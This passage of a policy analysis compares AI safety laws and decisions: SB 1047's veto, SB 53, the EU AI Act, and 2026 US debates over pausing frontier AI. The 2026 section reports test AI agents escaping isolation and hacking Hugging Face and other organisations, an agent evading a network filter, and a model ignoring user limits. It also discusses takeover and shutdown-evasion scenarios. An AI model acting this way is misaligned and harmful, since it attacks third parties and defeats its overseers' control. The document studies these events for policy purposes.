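The legislature passed the bill by 30 votes to 9 in the Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

He also wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and praised federal work against "demonstrable risks". An unprecedented catastrophe can't be demonstrated in advance, so the two positions are consistent only if evidence includes projections. He seems to have thought it does, since he complained that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". But he didn't say what such an analysis would have to find, so a legislator drafting a new bill couldn't tell from the message whether a well-argued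 1% chance of catastrophe would be enough, or whether a model would first have to help someone build a weapon.

Newsom objected mainly to the compute threshold. He thought that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since small, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also thought it would burden large models even when they were used for basic tasks. The first objection supports a broader law and the second a narrower one, but they are consistent because a compute threshold can miss dangerous models while also covering low-risk uses.

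He wanted the law to consider whether a system is used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Those criteria suit harms such as biased hiring decisions, but they fit the bill's worst cases less well. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent is just as dangerous when someone uses it at home. The setting matters more for attacks on infrastructure, where the danger depends partly on whether the AI already runs the power grid.

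Governor Gavin Newsom opened his veto message on SB 1047 by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He warned that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", but he didn't estimate that loss or mention companies leaving the state. He compared the bill with regulation based on a system's actual risks, without estimating the cost of either.

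A line-by-line reply on the blog thezvi objected that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That fairly describes much of the text, but it plays down the provisions that could have stopped a product's release, which were the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the accompanying fines.

### Acting before harm is proven

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise on rules for frontier models. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

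The group faced what AI policy specialists call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may impose useless or expensive rules, while one that waits for proof may act too late. The group would accept simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. It pointed out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without seeing one explode.

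The analogy is weaker for AI, which has no well-tested theory like the physics of a bomb. The experts said they did not know whether people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but thought the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious if so. They gave no probability that the warnings are right, so this argument alone would support almost any precaution, including a pause.

They recommended much milder measures. Companies should publish their safety practices and report dangerous incidents, and the state should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. The group drew partly on the history of tobacco companies, which knew about the harm of smoking long before the public did. The recommended measures provide information with little burden on companies and leave stronger rules for later, but somebody has to act on that information in time.

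### SB 53

Wiener turned many of these recommendations into SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An analysis from that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), gives the bill's definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

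The main differences from SB 1047 are in what developers must do:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Harm covered | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
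| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine for a first violation, $1 billion training run | $100 million | $1 million |

SB 53 covers nearly the same worst case as the earlier bill. Its threshold for damage is higher, but it adds the case of a model evading control, which is how most extinction scenarios begin. It places a much smaller burden on developers, and by the definition used here it is not a restriction. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new frontier model. Smaller developers only have to publish basic facts about each new model.

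Models had grown more capable since the veto of SB 1047, and the expert group thought the evidence on weapons risks had strengthened. SB 53 was still less strict than SB 1047, which suggests that the worst-case forecast did not determine the outcome.

A duty to disclose was easier to accept than liability, partly because the leading companies had already promised to do much of what it required, so complying added little cost. People who disagree about the danger can also agree on a disclosure rule, because a developer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million can comply as easily as one who thinks it is 10%. Under SB 1047, a court would have had to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, and the developer couldn't know in advance how it would rule. Uncertainty over liability was the main complaint in Encina Advisors' slides.

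Developers can be fined for breaking their own published framework or making misleading statements, and California's ordinary negligence law still applies if a careless release injures somebody. But the special duty to prevent a catastrophe that nobody had observed, which carried large fines, was dropped.

According to the committee's September analysis, legislators made further concessions to opponents by dropping an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In an earlier concession, in July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose to make developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, instead of requiring that they be able to. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

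The official estimates again cover only the state's spending, not developers' compliance costs. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) puts the Department of Justice's costs at about $2 million a year and the planning of CalCompute at $2.5 million in total. These figures are for the July version of the bill, and legislators later moved responsibility for incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. According to GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*, the Department of Justice has since asked for $4.3 million to carry out several new laws, including SB 53.

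SB 53 took effect in January 2026, together with laws on more familiar harms. One requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and another requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. A bill described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) would enrol AI auditors with the state and set minimum standards for their work. A proposed ballot measure would create a commission to oversee some frontier AI companies. State analysts expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly recovered from the companies, but could not say whether companies would change their research or investment in response.

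### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate smaller models that are just as capable, and can change the threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

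At SB 1047's rate of $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, a model at the European threshold of 10²⁵ would cost about $10 million to train. The Commission explained in 2023 that the threshold captured the most advanced models then available, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold therefore reflected the models of the time rather than a calculation of how danger grows with compute. The federal bill before Congress uses the same figure to trigger a pause.

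The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but it gives no probability for any systemic risk. Its preamble lists major accidents, help with chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves and loss of human control. Large-scale harm to public health, safety or society can count as a systemic risk, with no minimum number of deaths. Unlike SB 53, the Act can lead to restrictions on AI development, because the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

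### What the Commission costed

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The assessment compared five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. This is the most formal comparison of alternatives behind any of these laws, but it has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The member states and the European Parliament added those rules during negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and added the compute threshold in the final deal of December 2023. The Commission did not publish a new impact assessment for these additions.

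Its cost figures therefore concern high-risk systems. For an average system costing €170,000, the Commission expected a supplier to pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have its compliance checked. Together, these would add 5% to 9% to the system's cost.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that later also opposed SB 1047, replied in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It also warned that a small company could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, answered that the Center had misused them. They said it had taken a maximum overhead of 17%, meant for high-risk systems at companies with no relevant procedures, and applied it far too widely, in effect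 presenting a worst-case cost as the expected one.

The gap between €7,000 and €400,000 comes largely from the cost of a quality management system. The supporting study estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A start-up with a single product would therefore pay up to about €400,000 in the first year. A company that spreads the set-up cost over 20 products would pay €10,000 to €17,000 for each, and one that already has a system would pay much less. Both figures could apply to real companies, but only the Commission's was meant as an average.

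None of this helps estimate the cost of the rules for general-purpose models. For a developer that spent €100 million training a model, €7,000 is negligible, but a delayed release might matter a great deal. Neither side tried to estimate the cost of such a delay.

### The 2026 delay

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It argued that the technical standards that companies needed were late, so companies would have to spend money on compliance without knowing what would satisfy the rules, and might have to redo the work. European executives had asked for a two-year pause in the rules a few months earlier, citing competitiveness. The Commission also expected simpler paperwork to save smaller companies at least €225 million a year.

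The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the duties were originally due to start, according to The National Law Review. The duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. Digital rights groups objected that people would go without the promised protection for longer. The €225 million doesn't include harm from the delay, such as faulty systems rejecting job applicants.

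The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, so the delay was not a European retreat on catastrophic risk. It does show that arguments about compliance costs can persuade lawmakers to postpone rules, though these rules concerned familiar harms rather than forecasts of extinction.

### Stated reasons

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
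|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage; supporters also cited extinction | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Large-scale harm to society, including loss of control |
| Probability | None | None | None |
| Costs estimated | State spending, by state agencies; Encina Advisors predicted departures without estimating them | State spending, by state agencies | None by the Commission; its 2021 figures cover high-risk systems |
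| Alternatives compared | Rules based on a system's actual risks, without costs | SB 1047's stricter duties, without costs | None in an impact assessment |

Documents like these record the reasons officials were willing to give publicly. They are good evidence of what the official case left out, such as a probability or an estimate of forgone benefits, though officials may have discussed both in private. They are much weaker evidence of why officials decided as they did. For example, Newsom and Encina Advisors both cited the 32 leading companies, but the count came from a public list in Forbes, so the shared figure doesn't show that Newsom had read the slides or believed their prediction.

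Twelve days before the veto, Newsom said at a technology conference in San Francisco that he worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. His veto message doesn't mention open source. He may have changed his mind about its importance or thought that an argument about thresholds would be easier to defend.

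## The 2026 decisions on slowing frontier AI in the United States

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would limit AI development. The restrictions that took effect that year were voluntary, and companies adopted most of them after their own AI systems had attacked other organisations' computers. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also reached four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic's Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, and a Meta model had hacked another company.

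### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous abilities. Under the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. That version required OpenAI to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

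A company that follows this rule treats a model as dangerous unless its testers can show that it isn't, so the decision doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely the danger is. Anthropic had done the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction.

Testers can rarely rule out much. If a model fails at a task 100 times in a row, they can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%, and an attacker may be able to try thousands of times.

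The rule works well when the precaution imposes only a small burden. Suppose, in the arbitrary units used earlier, that extra controls impose a burden of 10 whether or not a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model without them does 1,000 units of harm. The controls are then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1%, which is roughly what "cannot rule out" means in ordinary speech. If abandoning the model imposes a burden of 300, the chance has to be above 30% to justify it. A company that applied "cannot rule out" to both decisions would be right to add the controls but probably wrong to abandon the model.

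Most of the precautions OpenAI and Anthropic took were brief. The table draws on the companies' statements and reports by Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

| Company | What it limited | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August |
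| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, with no end date |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

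On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the possibility that had led it to stop work in August. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber abilities. A company following maximin, with a catastrophic cyberattack as its worst outcome, would have been very unlikely to release the model even with these restrictions. OpenAI used the worst case to decide when to add safeguards, and then judged whether the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders have much less evidence for checking that judgement than for checking whether a pause took place.

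OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. The September pause came after an agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. In both cases OpenAI was responding to something its systems had done, which is easier to justify to investors and customers than responding to what the systems might be able to do.

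### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

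The reasoning is that restraint achieves little if somebody else runs the same risk anyway. This argument is more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. If a careless rival already sells a model that can help terrorists make a weapon, a second such model adds little danger, because the terrorists can use the first one. But if each company's system has an independent 10% chance of escaping control, adding a second system raises the chance that at least one escapes from 10% to 19%.

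Clauses like these also make each company's restraint depend partly on the least careful developer. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it could lower its standards to match a rival's, though OpenAI decides whether it has met those conditions.

When Senator Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, his office cited the companies' statements that they would halt or pause if their systems became hard to operate safely, and complained that none had taken "meaningful steps" to honour them, MeriTalk reports. OpenAI had by then paused some of its training for two weeks, so the complaint depends on how much a company must give up for a step to count as meaningful. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge is stronger evidence for Sanders's complaint.

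### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with the scale continuing to grow from there.

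This worst case is more specific than most. It includes a mechanism, a size and a date, so anyone can check by September 2027 whether such a swarm has appeared. But Amodei gives no probability. He says that it "could" happen and that he worries about it, which is compatible with a chance of 2% or 60%.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*) and also promised to admit outside evaluators.

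Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thinks "an extra year or two" of safety research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This argument from option value depends on his claim that researchers would now learn something in the extra time.

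The essay opens with what a delay would put at risk. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he never estimates how many people would die during the extra year or two. By the rough arithmetic used earlier, if new medicine would halve the death rate, delaying it by two years saves more lives than it loses only if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. If that meant everybody dying, cutting it to just under 24% would be enough, so his conclusion would easily hold on his own figures. It would not hold on the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, because even eliminating that risk would lower the chance of extinction by less than one point.

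According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he thinks the lead over China limits how long democracies can slow down on their own. To protect that lead, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. But the estimates given earlier put the lead at under a year, or about a year if Chinese companies stopped learning from American models, which is too short for a two-year delay. A delay that long would also require an agreement with China or much tighter controls on chips.

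Those two sources of time may conflict. China's commerce ministry responded to the essay within two days, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that it was responding in part to the request to withhold chips. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Beijing might have objected to any American proposal, but it has little reason to join a slowdown if it believes the purpose is to keep China behind.

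### Suspicion of self-interest

Many readers wondered what Anthropic stood to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, has had two profitable quarters in a row, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

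Critics on the right share this suspicion but reach a different conclusion. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that a coordinated slowdown may protect large companies, because they can absorb compliance costs and shape common standards more easily than newcomers. It adds that Amodei was OpenAI's research director in 2019, when the company withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 as too risky, and that "GPT-2 didn't destroy civilization". But the column also says that OpenAI's fears then were about fake news, impersonation and spam. Its better point is that warnings should be specific enough for others to check later, which holds regardless of who was right about GPT-2.

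A company can profit from a true statement, so its self-interest doesn't show whether the warning is true. Self-interest is more useful for predicting which limits a company will propose. A limit on everyone's rate of progress keeps companies in their existing ranking, and Anthropic was at or near the top. The six-week delay and the evaluators are better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic accepted them whether or not other companies did the same. However, a company about to sell shares may also gain from being seen as careful.

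At the end of November, Amodei (2026) replied in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says this has been true at some times but not others. He also notes a tension that Amodei acknowledges. Anthropic hopes to raise the industry's standards by example, and its example has more influence if it leads, but leading speeds everyone up.

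The sequel set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

The next day, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

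Lifland and Amodei both fear losing control of AI and a Chinese victory, but they disagree about how much safety research another year or two would buy. If that is enough time to learn how to align a superintelligent system, Amodei's plan gets most of the benefit with a fraction of the downsides, but if the problem needs ten years, his plan delays medical advances and leaves most of the danger in place. Neither has evidence that would persuade the other, because the rate at which safety research reduces the danger has not been measured. Gan had to take a figure for it from an illustration.

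### The administration's answer

President Trump immediately rejected a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there. At the United Nations later that month, he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports. Executive Order 14409 had already set the administration's policy. It rules out mandatory licences before release and rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation, but includes some measures against national security risks, according to The Standard. In June, Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to show new models to the government before public release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary.

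The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary too. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes the companies as having promised to "self-police". The administration also agreed with China in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

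None of these measures is a restriction as the term is used here, because a developer can comply with all of them and still release any model at any time. Together they suggest that the administration accepts that AI poses some danger and will act on it as long as doing so doesn't cause delays. Trump's refusal to "stifle growth" fits Sanders's guess that he worries mainly about the economy, but Trump didn't estimate how much growth a slowdown would sacrifice.

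### Losing to China as the opposing worst case

Trump's phrase "whoever wins AI wins" implies a worst-case forecast in which the country that loses the AI race is left with nothing. On that view, a country should accept almost any other risk to avoid losing. Amodei makes a milder version of this argument when he says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Neither of them says how likely a Chinese victory would be under a particular slowdown, or how bad it would be compared with losing control of AI.

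Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control its own AI.

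A forecaster could answer Bauschard by estimating three quantities. Suppose a slowdown lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by x and raises the chance of Chinese dominance by y. Let C be the loss from the catastrophe and D the loss from Chinese dominance. Leaving other costs aside, the slowdown is worthwhile if

x × C > y × D

If a slowdown lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of Chinese dominance by 20, it is worthwhile only if Chinese dominance would be less than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. People who think the catastrophe means extinction may consider Chinese dominance far less than a quarter as bad, while people who think it means an expensive botnet would consider Chinese dominance far worse. Much of the disagreement about the race is therefore about which catastrophe people have in mind, which they often don't specify.

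The administration's chip policy is some evidence of how much weight it gives to losing. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of these chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

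A government that applied maximin to the race would not have approved those sales. Supporters argue that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is possible, but it justifies the sales by their likely outcome and ignores the worst one. The fear of losing to China seems to have counted more against a slowdown than against exports. In November the department tightened one rule, on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, and members of both parties tried to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill.

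### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban.

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that in the European Union triggers only testing and reporting duties. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models by mid-2025, so the pause would reach well beyond the two or three leading companies. It would stop companies from training or modifying covered systems and from deploying unreleased ones.

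The pause has no end date, and it could take a long time to staff the new Department of Artificial Intelligence and write its safety rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. An estimate of the pause's cost would have to cover a range from perhaps one year to several. But HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* notes that the president appoints the department's secretary. A president who disliked the pause could therefore fill the posts quickly and have the secretary write lenient rules.

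The ban on modifying covered systems, read literally, would also stop a developer from retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw. Researchers could study existing large models but not test new ways of training them. In Gan's simulations, most of the benefit of a pause came from moving the freed compute to safety research. A pause that forbids much of that research would probably achieve far less, unless the department allowed exceptions.

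The permanent ban is narrower in one respect than the sponsors first suggested. Their summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill's press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Under the bill, nobody could develop, deploy, own or fund such a system.

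The permanent ban is much broader because it also covers "precursor" traits. HK01 lists these as evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and self-improving. By that list, the ban might already apply to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in the incidents that Sanders gives as the reason for his bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes similar traits as part of the definition of superintelligence itself, so the two sources disagree on where the boundary is.

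An unclear boundary matters more when the penalties are severe. A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty": it would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. It could also forfeit its assets. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who did not make the decisions could be barred from the industry for ten years. By comparison, California's SB 53 caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. A careful company at risk of dissolution would stay well away from anything a prosecutor might call a precursor. The loss of useful products that the law was never meant to forbid would therefore be another drawback of the bill.

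Sanders and Casar's summary gives neither a probability of catastrophe nor an estimate of what the pause would cost. The Congressional Budget Office must estimate the budgetary cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, but this bill had only been referred to a committee in each chamber. Neither the office nor the White House's Council of Economic Advisers appears to have published an estimate. A budget estimate would mostly cover federal spending and revenue, as the California estimates covered the state's, and would leave out delayed medicine and most of the loss to customers.

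### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor of the bill, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day 1".

The bill's prospects improved less than one would expect from those numbers. It expires with the old Congress at the beginning of January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if every Democrat voted for it, ending a Senate filibuster would take four Republican votes. Trump would presumably veto it, and reaching the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also still disagree about which committee should handle AI. Some incoming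 committee leaders oppose a special panel because they want to keep the subject in their own committees.

Voters did not clearly ask for a pause either. In one exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. But Tom's Hardware attributes much of the anger to electricity bills, noise and pollution. A member of Congress who interprets the result as concern about extinction could therefore be responding to people who wanted cheaper power.

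Most of the rival bills would let developers continue until something specific happened:

| Proposal | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ operations, or a precursor trait | Pause or permanent ban |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ability to improve itself recursively | Ban until safeguards exist |
| FRONTIER Act | Finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary may suspend development or use |
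| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain catastrophic incidents | Homeland security secretary may order a shutdown |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department tests the model |

The triggers require very different amounts of evidence. Suppose officials believe a model has between a 1% and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe within the next few years. A secretary using OpenAI's August rule would act, because officials can't rule a catastrophe out. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would probably have to wait, because it would be hard to call the same risk "imminent". The AI Kill Switch Act requires the least forecasting, since somebody only has to notice that a catastrophe has begun, but by then a shutdown order works only if the system still obeys it.

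The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties and also requires audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, his Democratic co-author, was rewriting it in November without his agreement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors and would override only state laws that are less strict. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and wants a federal law with independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them.

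The 2025 bill is the only one in the table designed to produce a forecast. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that, within 90 days, the Energy Department would have to begin testing how likely a system is to cause "adverse AI incidents", which range from loss of control to attacks on infrastructure. Extinction risk would be as hard to estimate with these tests as with other methods, but the tests could give legislators better numbers for smaller disasters, which are also the most likely to persuade them.

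### The actors compared

| | Worst case named | Costs of restriction counted | Alternative left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Critical cyber model; people losing control of AI; one person or company gaining too much power | None in public | Limits that hold whatever rivals do |
| Amodei | A botnet that takes over the internet, with worse to follow | Delayed cures and a lost lead, without figures | A negotiated pause of many years |
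| Trump administration | China winning the race | Lost growth and a lost lead, without figures | A binding limit short enough to keep the lead |
| Sanders and Casar | AI destroying or disempowering humanity | None; Casar mentions medical breakthroughs | A slowdown without a halt |

The actors name different worst cases, and each names the one that its preferred policy is best at preventing. Each also leaves out the alternatives that would most weaken the case for that policy. Trump's argument works against a long unilateral halt, but a three-month delay before each release would leave some of the American lead intact, even on the lower estimates. Sanders uses the image of a cliff to dismiss anyone who would only "ease up on the gas pedal", but he doesn't compare his pause with a slowdown that would preserve more of the benefits, or say how far away the cliff is.

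Amodei comes closest to weighing the danger of AI against the costs of slowing it, perhaps because he believes in both more strongly than the others do. He argues against a full pause but does not consider the version that Lifland recommends, in which the United States pauses first and resumes if China refuses to join. If talks with China failed, that version would lose much less than a permanent halt, though how much less would depend on how quickly American negotiators recognised the failure.

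One user who replied to Ansari's post said he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider, because medical research that uses AI might save his life. Whether her pause would delay that research depends on whether the research needs models larger than those already on sale. None of the bill's sponsors has published an estimate of that.
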